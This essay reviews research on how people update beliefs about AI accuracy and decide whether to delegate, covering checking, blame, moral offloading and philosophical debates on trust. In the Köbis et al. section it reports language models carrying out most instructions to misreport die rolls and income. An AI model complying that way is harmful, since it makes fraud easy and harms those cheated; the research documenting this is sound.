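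The worker's guarantee also depends on her knowing both accuracies, which real people have to guess. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants chose which of two AI agents to delegate to, Data-AI or Prompt-AI, and 82% chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who chose Prompt-AI believed on average that it was the better agent, when Data-AI was better. People can therefore follow the rule and still delegate to the wrong system if their beliefs about accuracy are wrong.

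### How a belief about accuracy should change

Suppose the analyst starts out believing that the system gets 70% of clauses right. She holds this belief about as firmly as if she had already watched it label ten clauses and get seven right. Statisticians describe such a belief as a prior worth ten observations. Under the Beta-Binomial rule, a standard way to update a belief about a success rate, she adds each new result to this imaginary record and works out the new proportion:

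new belief = (imagined successes + observed successes) / (imagined cases + observed cases)

If the next label is wrong, she has seven successes in eleven cases, and her belief should fall from 70% to about 63.6%. If it is right, she has eight in eleven, and her belief should rise to about 72.7%. The error changes her belief by 6.4 points and the success by only 2.7, because she already expected the system to be right. So trust that falls faster than it rises is not in itself a sign of bias.

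How much she should revise her starting belief depends on how many observations it is worth. If it were worth 100, a single error would lower it only to 69.3%. If it were worth ten, someone who lowered it half as far as the rule requires would end up at about 66.8% after one error.

Even perfect updating takes time. If the system were right on only three of the next ten clauses, the analyst's record would be ten successes in twenty cases, and she should believe that it is right half the time, still well above its 30% accuracy on the latest ten. The person who moves half as far from the earlier 70% would believe 60%. The gap between people's beliefs and a system's real accuracy may therefore come partly from slow learning and partly from having seen too few cases.

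### An experiment with three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured beliefs, self-confidence and delegation trial by trial. They recruited 240 American adults online and paid a bonus for performance. Each participant did three tasks of ten trials with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time when judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when planning a day's travel, and 90% when answering questions about pictures. They varied the order of the tasks so that each came first, second and third equally often.

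Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were in their own ability and how likely the AI was to be right. On each trial, they chose to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and their own if they had given one, and updated their ratings. Participants therefore learned about the AI even on trials where they had not used it, unlike the operator running a pump by hand.

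To work out how much each person should have revised their belief about the AI, Biswas and colleagues asked before each task what the person would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. The smaller the gap between the two replies, the more firmly the person holds their starting belief. Someone at 70% who would move to 72.7% after a right answer and 63.6% after a wrong one is treating that belief as worth ten observations. Someone who would move to 76% or 56% is treating it as worth four.

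Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about 0.52 times as far as the Beta-Binomial rule required. At that rate, one error would lower the analyst's estimate from 70% to about 66.7%. Some replies made no sense, such as expecting more of the AI after a mistake. The strictest check on the replies left 3,430 updates to analyse, and looser checks that kept up to 6,560 gave similar figures, between 0.47 and 0.49.

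A figure of 0.52 means that people reacted to real results about half as strongly as their own replies to the hypothetical questions implied. They may have updated too little, or overestimated in advance how much one answer would sway them. Random error in the replies also explains some of the shortfall, because error in a predictor pulls this kind of estimate towards zero. Even people who updated perfectly would therefore have scored somewhat below 1.

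People seem to learn differently from a track record depending on whose they think it is. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought it belonged to the human. An AI system may therefore need a longer run of successes than a person to raise expectations by the same amount.

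In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of propensity to trust automation was associated with a starting belief 8.4 percentage points higher. People who knew more about AI also started with higher expectations. Because beliefs then changed slowly, someone who started with high expectations could keep them for most of a ten-trial task.

### Whether belief counts for more than self-confidence

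Biswas and colleagues then used the ratings from before each trial to predict whether participants would delegate. In a model that included both ratings, belief in the AI had a coefficient of 1.92 and self-confidence a coefficient of −1.54. These are changes in the log-odds of delegating for a move across the whole scale, from 0 to 100, which few people would make. A change of 10 points is easier to interpret.

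The odds of delegating are the chance that a person delegates divided by the chance that she does not. Raising her belief in the AI by 10 points multiplies these odds by e^0.192, or about 1.21. Raising her self-confidence by 10 points multiplies them by e^−0.154, or about 0.86. Someone who would otherwise delegate half the time would delegate about 55% of the time if her belief in the AI were 10 points higher, about 46% if her self-confidence were 10 points higher, and about 51% if both were.

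The joint model gives little support to the paper's conclusion that belief in the AI is the main driver of delegation and that self-confidence has a weaker effect. Ten points less self-confidence multiplies the odds of delegation by about 1.17, close to the 1.21 for ten points more belief. The coefficients differ in size by 0.38, which could easily be chance given standard errors of 0.32 for belief and 0.34 for self-confidence. Self-confidence did predict delegation in the joint model, although the paper's introduction states that it did not once the analysis allowed for beliefs.

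If anything, these results fit the older comparison account rather well. If people delegate according to the difference between trust and self-confidence, the two coefficients should be equal in size and opposite in sign, and the data are compatible with that. The comparison account would also explain why self-confidence had a weaker effect, at −1.12, when Biswas and colleagues left belief out of the model. People who find a question easy may expect both themselves and the AI to get it right, and these expectations have opposite effects on delegation. An analysis that includes only one of them will tend to underestimate its effect.

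Some evidence suggests that belief matters more. Participants' self-confidence before a task did not predict their choices on its first trial, with a coefficient of −0.23. But with only 720 choices and a standard error of 0.62, the analysis could have missed a fairly large effect. People may also need some experience of a task before they act on their self-confidence.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), by contrast, cites work by Chong and colleagues suggesting that self-confidence may contribute more to reliance than confidence in the AI does. It also notes that people are less likely to ask other people for advice when they are confident in their own abilities.

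There may be no general answer to whether confidence in the AI or self-confidence matters more, because an experiment's design affects which one seems to. Biswas and colleagues varied their AI's accuracy from 30% to 90%, which gave participants good reason to keep changing their minds about it, but they did nothing comparable to participants' own ability. In a study that kept the AI the same and moved people between tasks they were good and bad at, self-confidence would probably have explained more of their choices. The researchers also did not assign people's beliefs at random, so some of the link between belief and delegation could reflect a general liking for AI that encourages both.

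The choice was also simpler than most decisions about AI. Participants either answered or let the AI answer, while an analyst using a chatbot can ask follow-up questions, rewrite half of a draft or check only the risky parts. Biswas and colleagues defend the yes-or-no design by arguing that many products give users this kind of choice, for example when a code editor suggests a line that a programmer can accept or ignore. The design fits those products better than a long conversation, in which people make many small decisions and may never hand over the whole task.

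### From one task to the next

An analyst who finds that a system summarises contracts well may next ask it to forecast sales. Her experience with contracts may tell her little about how well it forecasts, but she must start with some belief. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants seemed to carry over part of their belief about the AI from one task to the next. In the main analysis, a belief in the AI that was 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief 3.0 points higher in the next. In a simpler analysis, the starting belief was 4.3 points higher.

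Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over as a mistake, on the grounds that the tasks were unrelated and a rational person would start afresh. The participants believed they were dealing with one assistant, and poor performance on grammar is some evidence that its makers did a poor job overall. It would be a mistake to carry over more than the real connection between the tasks justifies, but the experiment does not establish how much that is.

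A more serious doubt is whether beliefs carried over at all, since people who rate AI highly on everything would do so both at the end of one task and at the start of the next. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with herself, as Ehrhardt did with the American panel, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points for every 10 and was no longer statistically significant. This analysis probably underestimates the carry-over, because it has only two observations for each person and the starting beliefs it compares had already influenced the later ratings used to predict them.

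The random order of the tasks provides better evidence, because chance decided whether a participant had just worked with an accurate or an inaccurate AI. In an analysis that left out participants' beliefs, 10 points of extra accuracy in the previous task raised the next starting belief by about 0.9 points. A participant who had just finished the 90% task would therefore start about 5 points higher than one who had just finished the 30% task. Experience in one task does seem to affect expectations in the next, but less than the headline figure suggests.

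Operators in Muir and Moray's plant generalized less. Their distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components or other systems. The two sets of results may be consistent, because a plant has visibly separate machines, while a chatbot checks grammar and plans trips through the same text box. Its users may well regard it as one component with several functions.

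People seem to assume an AI system that is good at one thing will be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate AI agents' performance relative to their own. If the comparison account is right, this should lead them to delegate too much.

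Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this kind of generalisation with real language models. Across 79 tasks, they collected 19,000 examples of how people who had seen a model get one question right or wrong judged its chances on another. People generalised in consistent ways that software could predict. But when the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to use them for. People who see a strong model answer some questions correctly may expect it to succeed on others, and so delegate questions that it gets wrong.

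One reason is that people judge AI by what humans find hard. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people treat an AI's failure on a task humans find easy, or its success on one they find hard, as strong evidence about its overall performance. If the system miscounts the pages in a contract, the analyst may conclude that it cannot understand an indemnity clause. Counting that one error as three would lower her belief from 70% to about 54%, instead of the 63.6% given by the Beta-Binomial rule. Her inference might be sound for a human assistant, since someone who cannot count pages probably cannot do legal analysis. But AI systems have a different pattern of strengths, and Dreyfuss and Raux found that judging them by human difficulty could lead people to make poor choices about adopting them.

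This can be true alongside the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found, even though the two look like opposites. People may update too little after an ordinary result and too much after one that strikes them as revealing, and an average of 0.52 over thousands of trials could hide both patterns. Researchers have studied strong reactions to visible errors separately.

### When nobody marks the answers

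Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment learned within seconds whether the AI had been right. Some real uses offer similarly quick feedback, since a programmer can run a line of code to see if it works. The analyst usually doesn't get that feedback. If a summary leaves out a clause, she may not find out until a dispute a year later, if at all.

The Beta-Binomial rule needs a count of successes and errors, and without feedback she has to guess at it. Suppose she counts every summary as a success unless something goes visibly wrong. After 20 summaries with no complaints, her imaginary record stands at 27 successes in 30 cases, and she believes the system is 90% accurate. She would believe the same if its real accuracy were 75% and the mistakes had gone unnoticed. Her confidence can therefore keep rising with use even though she has learned almost nothing about the system's accuracy,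 and this happens most easily on tasks where errors are hardest to see.

Biswas and colleagues also scripted the AI's answers, fixing its accuracy in each task so that they could calculate how beliefs ought to change. The accuracy of a real language model varies with the wording of a request and the details of the case. Because the scripted AI always had the same accuracy on the same task, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the task, whether grammar or travel planning. The AI was also only 30% accurate at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, which is worse than a coin toss, and users of a current model would not expect it to do so badly.

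### Self-confidence after working with AI

The comparison account treats trust and self-confidence as separate judgments that a person can compare. Lee and Moray's operators seem to have kept them separate, but working with an AI system can change how people judge their own ability.

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) had people use AI on problems from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They did better with AI but greatly overestimated how well they had done. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their results less accurately. A second study, which offered 452 people money to judge their results accurately, found the same pattern.

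How this affects delegation depends on whether the analyst credits the system or herself for her good results. If she credits the system, she will delegate more. If she credits herself, she may raise her estimate of her own accuracy from the correct 85% to 95%. On the figures used earlier, her own work would then seem to be worth 75, compared with 73 for the system, and she would keep a job she should hand over. In both cases, working with the system has changed how she compares herself with it, even though her skill is the same.

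A display of the system's confidence could have a similar effect. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) builds on the finding that members of a group tend to drift towards each other's level of confidence, and that the change lasts after the group work ends. If people drift towards an AI's confidence in the same way, they become more or less sure of themselves with no change in ability. The experiment measured participants' self-confidence on 40 tasks done alone, as a baseline for detecting this shift. Explanations of an AI's output may also affect how people judge their own ability, and through that whether they delegate. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments on this question with domain experts.

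The kind of help a system gives may also affect how well people judge their own performance. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of AI support for memory and for judgement. Handing over parts of the work distorted the match between their confidence and their performance. A doctor who lets a system keep track of the symptoms but makes the diagnosis herself may find it hard to tell how well she would have done alone.

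In a controlled experiment, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, found that AI improved performance more for people with low ability, and that the benefit also depended on how accurate people's beliefs about their own ability were. The decision rule would predict the first result, since people with low ability have the most to gain by following a better judge. But on the comparison account, those who don't know their ability is low have little inclination to delegate.

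## The view that people can delegate without trust

An analyst who labels 85% of contract clauses correctly may do better by letting a system that gets only half of them right label them first and then checking its work, if she can spot most of its mistakes quickly. On the comparison account, however, she should do the work herself, because she has little trust in the system and a good deal in herself.

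Her case supports the view that people can delegate without trust, because a check can protect her even if she has a poor opinion of the system. Another argument for this view is that people often hand over decisions, or refuse to, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as who will take the blame. Some philosophers go further and hold that nobody can trust a thing that has no goodwill and cannot make commitments, which would mean that everyone who has delegated to an AI system did so without trusting it.

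### Checking in place of trust

Most definitions connect trust with the possibility of being harmed. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust exists only if the user sees a risk. If someone already knows the answer, an AI system's wrong answer cannot harm her, so a researcher can learn nothing about trust from her reaction. Much the same would be true if a check caught every mistake the system made.

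Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) define a doctor's trust in a medical AI as relying on it while doing little to supervise it. A doctor who verifies every diagnosis the system makes therefore relies on it without trusting it.

Real checks take time and miss some errors, so the analyst needs to know when one is worth making. She can use the expected-value rule from the comparison account to decide. As before, a right label is worth 100 to her and a wrong one is worth nothing. She subtracts 20 for each clause she labels herself and 2 for each one she gives to the system. This system is right only half the time, but she has a check that finds and repairs four errors in five. Out of 100 clauses, the system gets 50 wrong and the check repairs 40 of them, so 90 labels end up right.

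| | Labels right in the end | Cost per clause | Net value per clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 85% | 20 | 65 |
| System, no check | 50% | 2 | 48 |
| System, with a check costing 8 | 90% | 10 | 80 |
| System, with a check costing 30 | 90% | 32 | 58 |

If the check costs 8, she should use a system that would be a bad choice without the check, and she ends up with fewer errors than if she had labelled the clauses herself. If the check costs 30, which is above the break-even cost of 23, she should label the clauses herself.

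At a cost of 8, the check must also catch more than half of the system's errors for delegating to beat doing the work herself. Checking can introduce errors too. If she changed five of the system's 50 correct labels to wrong ones, the final accuracy would fall to 85% and the net value to 75.

How much work a check takes depends a lot on the kind of mistake it is meant to find. When the system marks a clause as risky and quotes the sentence it based this on, the analyst can look up that sentence in seconds. But if it marks a clause as safe because it missed a definition in an annex, she may have to read the annex to notice. Omissions take a lot of work to check for because finding one can mean doing the whole task again.

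Compensation can also limit a loss, even without checking. Suppose the vendor paid the analyst 40 for every wrong label. The unchecked system would then be worth 68 per clause, because she would receive 40 for half the labels, and she should use it instead of doing the work herself. The payment protects her as the threat of punishment does in Mayer and colleagues' example of cooperation without trust, although she still needs to believe that the vendor will pay.

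*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework from Google researchers for handing tasks to AI agents, gives verification a similar place. It lists "verifiable task execution" as a separate requirement from trust and reputation, and also asks for clear roles and boundaries. Its designers evidently expect to need trust as well as verification, so the framework supports checking only as a partial substitute for trust.

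One objection is that an analyst who checks the labels is only consulting the system, not delegating to it. This is correct for some kinds of checking. If she reads each clause, forms her own opinion and then compares it with the label, she is consulting the system and saves almost no work.

A quicker check leaves more to the system. She might confirm only that the sentence it quotes is in the contract and supports the label. In the example, 60 of the system's 100 labels pass, including ten that are wrong. She accepts those 60 without judging the clauses herself, and decides the other 40. She could also check ten clauses closely and accept the other 90 if the ten look good, or pay a junior colleague to do all the checking. In both cases she has delegated most of the judgement while keeping some protection against a bad result. The argument therefore works best for tasks where recognising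 a bad answer takes much less effort than producing a good one.

### Reasons to keep a decision

People care about more than accuracy and effort. Some want to make their own decisions even when someone else would make better ones.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, devised a way to measure in money how reluctant people are to cede control to an algorithm. They offered people a menu of choices that varied the payment for ceding control. If a person kept control when ceding it would have paid better, the money she gave up measured her reluctance. The researchers ran the experiment with and without information about the algorithm's performance. The information made people more willing to rely on the algorithm when ceding control was the more expensive option, but they still used it too little.

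That reluctance could come from a dislike of algorithms or from a dislike of giving up decisions to anyone. To separate the two, the same researchers ran two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in *Delegating in the Age of AI* (2025). They asked each participant how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. Participants underused both agents, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did. They were also more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, which suggests that distrust of AI was not the main obstacle.

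Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that what looks like aversion to algorithms may be mostly a preference for making one's own decisions. In the earlier example, the checked system is worth 80 and the analyst's own work is worth 65, so she will turn down the system if she values deciding for herself at more than 15. Another explanation is that participants didn't fully believe what they heard about the agents' performance, or thought they were better than average. They would then have underused both agents even if they placed no value on control.

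*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments in economics, reports some evidence of overconfidence in hiring. In work by Dargnies and colleagues (2026), many managers chose not to delegate hiring decisions to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own ability to recruit. Feedback about their own errors led them to delegate more, but explaining how the algorithm weighted applicants' characteristics did not make people more willing to accept it. The comparison account explains this finding well, because the obstacle was the managers' excessive confidence in themselves.

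Blame is harder to fit into a comparison of accuracy. Allen and Choudhury (2022) found that experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm's advice than less experienced ones because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. Irlenbusch suggests that this aversion may be rational, since experts are often responsible for systems they neither control nor fully understand.

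A small amount of blame can be enough to change a decision. The earlier system gets 75% of clauses right, which is worth 73 per clause, while the analyst's own work is worth 65. Her firm might forgive her own mistakes but blame her for passing on the system's. If each mistake she passes on does more than 32 of damage to her reputation, she should refuse to delegate, because a quarter of the labels are wrong and a quarter of 32 is 8, the system's whole advantage. Her estimate of its accuracy hasn't changed, so a campaign to raise her trust would not address her reason for refusing.

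People also override a system because they want something other than what it was designed for. In another study that Irlenbusch describes, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that managers who could overrule an algorithm used that authority to pursue secondary aims, and so lost some of the gains from better predictions. They acted on prior beliefs or had conflicts of interest. Kawaguchi (2021) found that conflicts of interest could also stop retail workers from following an algorithm's advice. A manager who overrules a good recommendation to favour a friend may have no doubts about the algorithm.

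How people are paid also affects their reliance on algorithms. Greiner and colleagues (2026) found that people relied more on algorithmic advice when they were paid for their own performance, or competed in a tournament, than when they received a fixed wage. People on a fixed wage gain little from a more accurate answer, so they have less reason to use a system that would improve theirs. Under fixed pay, describing the algorithm as "human-augmented" also increased its use.

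Most of these findings concern people who do not delegate even though they have, or could have, a good opinion of the system. They show that trust is often not enough for delegation. Showing that people can delegate without trust requires cases in which they hand over a decision for some reason other than confidence in the result.

### Reasons to hand a decision over

One such reason is that moral decisions can be unpleasant to make. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave people a choice between donating $5 to provide a mosquito net for one child, which was the default, and donating $7 to provide vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could choose for themselves or delegate, and they knew that if they delegated they would never learn which charity got the money. The researchers paid out one donation in ten.

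In the first study, which had 800 participants, mostly students, 17% of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to another participant. In the second study, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% for the AI and 18.3% for a person. Participants had no information about the AI's method, quality or training data, so any trust they had in it could not have come from its record.

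Hüholt and Szech suspected that people were shifting responsibility. To test this, they made the choice hypothetical for half the participants in the second study. If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should delegate more often when a real donation is at stake.

| Share who delegated | Real consequences | Hypothetical consequences |
|---|---|---|
| To an AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| To another person | 15.9% | 20.7% |

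When the consequences were real, participants delegated more to the AI and less to a person, which the researchers had not expected. Saved effort cannot easily explain this. Participants with a real choice did save more effort by delegating, since those in the hypothetical version never had to say which charity they preferred, but that would have increased delegation to people as well.

Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its abilities higher when the consequences were real, averaging 2.81 on a five-point scale against 2.63 in the hypothetical version. Participants who could delegate to a person rather than the AI gave AI an average rating of 2.47 in both versions. Since the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, the difference probably comes from the situation rather than from who was in each group. Hüholt and Szech argue that people who want to be rid of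 a decision convince themselves that the AI will make it well.

If this is right, a favourable opinion of an AI system can result from wanting to delegate, and researchers who find the two together in a survey might easily mistake which came first. But the effects are small. Real consequences raised the rating by less than a fifth of a point and delegation to the AI by about four percentage points, and most people kept the decision for themselves. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, while 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. People may not admit to the second motive, or notice it, but many of these participants at least believed that they trusted the AI's judgement.

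*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which participants divided $10 between themselves and someone else. They could involve ChatGPT, but this made the task take much longer, so those who did cannot have been trying to save effort. About 35% involved it, and they gave away significantly less money than the others. They may have wanted to distance themselves from a selfish choice, or selfish people may simply have been more likely to involve the AI.

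Delegating a task to a machine can reduce the blame for a bad outcome. Irlenbusch reports that Feier and colleagues (2022) found people were more lenient toward someone whose machine had failed at a task than toward someone who had failed at it directly. Delegating to a human did not reduce punishment as much. An employee who expects her colleagues to react this way has a reason to use an AI system even if she thinks its work is no better than her own.

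The most extensive evidence on delegation and dishonesty comes from 13 experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first study, 597 people watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so a false report of six paid up to five cents extra. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups had a machine report for them, and differed in how they told it what to do:

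- **Rules.** The participant specified which number the machine should report for each possible roll. About 75% of this group asked for honest reports.
- **Examples.** The participant chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine on, ranging from honest to always six. About 50% chose the honest set.
- **A goal.** The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 15% set it fully to accuracy.

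Among those who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. Dishonesty rose as the instructions became vaguer and people could get the machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to. The 15% figure partly reflects a strict definition, which counted anyone who turned the dial one notch away from accuracy as a partial cheat. But the main results held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead.

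A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of them delegated whichever method of instruction they had, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so when the instructions could be vague. The chance to cheat without saying so changed what people asked the machine to do, but not how many delegated. The study is therefore good evidence that delegation can encourage dishonesty, but weaker evidence that people delegate in order to be dishonest.

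The result also depends on the interface. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for about as much cheating from human agents as from machines. In a similar experiment on tax, people instructing a machine intended it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for people instructing a human. The agents differed more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out only 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, all now well behind the best, carried out about 60% to 95%. After trying the task both ways, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future.

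Whether a person trusts a machine she uses to cheat depends on how trust is defined. Under Lee and See's definition, she may trust it a great deal, because she expects it to help her achieve her goal. In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish *performance trust*, an expectation that a system will do the job, from *moral trust*, an expectation that it is ethical and sincere. The participants in the Köbis study had performance trust, but they delegated without moral trust, and perhaps because of its absence.

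The donation experiments come closer to showing delegation without either kind of trust. Someone who hands over a hard choice because she does not want to make it needs no view about how well the AI will choose. But the participants who delegated to the AI tended to rate its abilities higher than the others did, by about 0.73 points out of five. Motives such as avoiding blame may reduce how much trust people need, or help to produce it, without removing it from the decision.

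### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Philosophers who deny that people can trust machines start by distinguishing trust from reliance. Suppose the analyst never carries an office key because a colleague always arrives at eight. If he oversleeps, she has to wait outside, but he has not wronged her, because he never knew she was counting on him. If he had promised to open up for her, she could feel let down. She relies on him in both cases but trusts him only in the second.

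Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) is a founding text of this tradition. On one account, trusting someone means counting on their goodwill. On another, which Katherine Hawley developed, it means counting on them to meet a commitment. In Everett and colleagues' summary, philosophers such as Ryan (2020) use these accounts to argue that genuine trust requires a trustee that can be moved by goodwill or respond to commitments, and that AI systems have no such motives. On this view, people can rely on an AI system as they rely on a chair, but what they call trust in AI is only reliance.

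If this is correct, the claim that people must trust an AI system before they adopt it is false for every system anyone has adopted. This refutes the claim easily, but it would not trouble a researcher who uses Lee and See's definition of trust. The more interesting disputes are about what separates trust from reliance, or where the commitment has to come from.

Hatherley argued that medical AI is not an appropriate object of trust if trust requires the motives that people look for in each other. In reply, Ferrario and colleagues accept that trust differs from reliance, but they define the difference by how closely a person watches the system, so the system's motives do not matter. This keeps the distinction useful for machines but leaves out betrayal, which Baier's followers thought made trust special.

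Everett and colleagues accept that trust in AI may, strictly speaking, be a conceptual mistake, but they argue that whether people treat AI systems as things they can trust is a separate question. People apply social rules to computers and see personalities in them. In one study, participants thought it made sense to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Ryan could accept this evidence and reply that people are making the mistake he describes. But a psychologist who wants to predict behaviour needs to know what people believe about a system, even if the belief is confused.

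Jacovi and colleagues describe a kind of trust, *contractual trust*, that does not require goodwill. A user has it when she believes that the AI model can keep a particular contract and accepts being vulnerable to what the model does. A contract here is any statement of what the model should do, such as getting answers right, protecting private data or treating people of different races equally. They insist that anyone discussing trust in AI should state the contract, since a person may trust a model to keep one contract but not another. The analyst, for example, might trust the system to keep her documents confidential while doubting half its labels.

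Stating the contract can change what looks like simple distrust. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time, no better than guessing, but whose errors follow a pattern. A user who knows the pattern can trust the model on the cases it gets right. Suppose the analyst has equal numbers of payment and liability clauses, and her system labels every payment clause correctly and every liability clause wrongly. She can delegate the payment clauses unchecked, for a net value of 98 each, and do the liability clauses herself, for 65 each. The average is 81.5, slightly better than the 80 she gets by checking everything. She trusts the system completely to label payment clauses and not at all to label liability clauses. These are separate contracts, and a single question about how much she trusts the system would probably produce an answer in between.

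The idea of contractual trust comes partly from Hawley, who emphasizes commitment. Other philosophers use that emphasis to argue that machines cannot be trusted. Jacovi and colleagues take the word "contract" to imply an obligation on the developer. The user can then hold the developer to a promise, although whether the promise is kept depends on how the model performs.

They also concede a good deal to the other side. They define AI as automation to which the user attributes intent, and say that trust in automation without attributed intent can be considered reliance. An analyst who thinks of the system as a filter for clauses only relies on it, while one who thinks of it as an assistant can trust it, even if both use the same software in the same way. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that contractual trust can also be mistaken,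 because a user may believe a system will keep a contract when nothing about the system justifies that belief.

### What depends on the word

Calling the behaviour "trust" or "reliance" does not change how many clauses the system gets wrong, how much effort a check takes or whether the analyst should use the system. An experimenter who counts how often people delegate will get the same number whichever word she uses.

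The word "trust" does matter for responsibility. Everett and colleagues report the worry that calling AI trustworthy treats it as a moral agent, and so draws attention away from the developers, users and regulators who could have prevented a failure. If the analyst says the system betrayed her, she is blaming something that can't answer for itself, when she could complain to the vendor that sold her a tool that didn't work as promised.

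This view also affects what researchers can sensibly measure. A widely used questionnaire on trust in automation includes the statement "The system has integrity" alongside statements about reliability. If only people can have integrity, respondents who agree with that statement may be confused, or may be judging the company that made the system. Combining their answers with the reliability scores would then mix separate beliefs, one of which may predict delegation much better than the other.

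### What checking leaves over

Those who hold that trust must come before delegation have a good reply to the argument from checking. A check is nearly always partial, so the person must still trust the system on whatever the check leaves out. In the analyst's case, ten labels in every hundred are still wrong after the check, and she does not know which, so she is vulnerable to those errors if she acts on all the labels.

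The ten errors she misses may be worse than average, because subtle errors are more likely to get past her. When the check costs 8, the system is worth 15 more per clause than her own work. That advantage disappears if each missed error causes an extra loss of more than 150, perhaps by leading to a lawsuit, and her own errors cause no such loss. She has to believe that such losses will not happen often.

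She must also have some confidence in the check. If she believes it catches four errors in five but it catches only two, the system is worth 60 per clause and she should have done the work herself. Similarly, Jacovi and colleagues say that a user who trusts a model because it did well in tests has "trust in the evaluation scheme". The tests justify that trust only if the test cases resemble the cases to come, the recorded answers are correct and the measure of success captures what the user needs. A check that worked well on supply contracts may miss half the errors in a lease.

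This reply shows that some trust usually remains, but the trust may be small, and much of it concerns something other than the AI system. An analyst who believes that the system is no better than a coin toss can reasonably delegate to it if her check costs 8 and catches more than half of its errors, provided that the errors it misses are not unusually costly. She also doesn't need to trust the system before she starts. She can try the check on old contracts whose clauses she has already labelled, where a mistake does no harm, and count how many errors it finds.

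## The view that trust should match what the system can do

An analyst who has tested a system on old contracts and counted its mistakes can judge whether her trust matches its performance. Human factors researchers think this match matters more than how much she trusts the system. In their view, more trust helps only people who trust too little, and a vendor who persuades people to trust a weak system harms them.

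Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two mistakes people make with automation. *Misuse* is relying on it where it doesn't work well enough, often because people unknowingly break an assumption it depends on. *Disuse* is rejecting automation that would have helped. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that could have improved the work. A campaign to raise trust might have helped the mills, but the ship's crew already relied on automation too much.

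### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways trust can match or fail to match a system. *Calibration* is how closely a person's level of trust matches the system's capability. If the analyst expects 80% of the labels on her contract clauses to be right, and 80% are, her trust is well calibrated. If she expects 95%, she overtrusts the system.

*Resolution* is how far trust changes when capability changes. Suppose the analyst uses three systems that are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and she expects 70%, 75% and 80%. Her average expectation is right, but she underestimates the difference between the best system and the worst. People's behaviour is similar. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on automation that diagnoses problems generally finds that people depend on it more as its reliability rises, but by less than the improvement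 warrants.

*Specificity* is whether a person trusts the right part of a system at the right time. The analyst who delegated only the payment clauses, which her system always labelled correctly, had high functional specificity. If she also had high temporal specificity, her trust would fall in the week when a faulty update made the labels worse.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether people notice such a decline. They had 131 people classify images with advice that supposedly came from an AI system, and made the advice much less accurate during one phase. After the advice got worse, participants reported more trust and less distrust, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

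A trusting disposition does not necessarily lead to misuse. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but say this needs more research.

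### Why final accuracy is not enough

The number of final answers people get right doesn't alone show whether they rely on a system well. If the system is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts all its answers will score 90% without judging any of them. Someone who corrects several of its errors but wrongly overrules it equally often will also score 90%.

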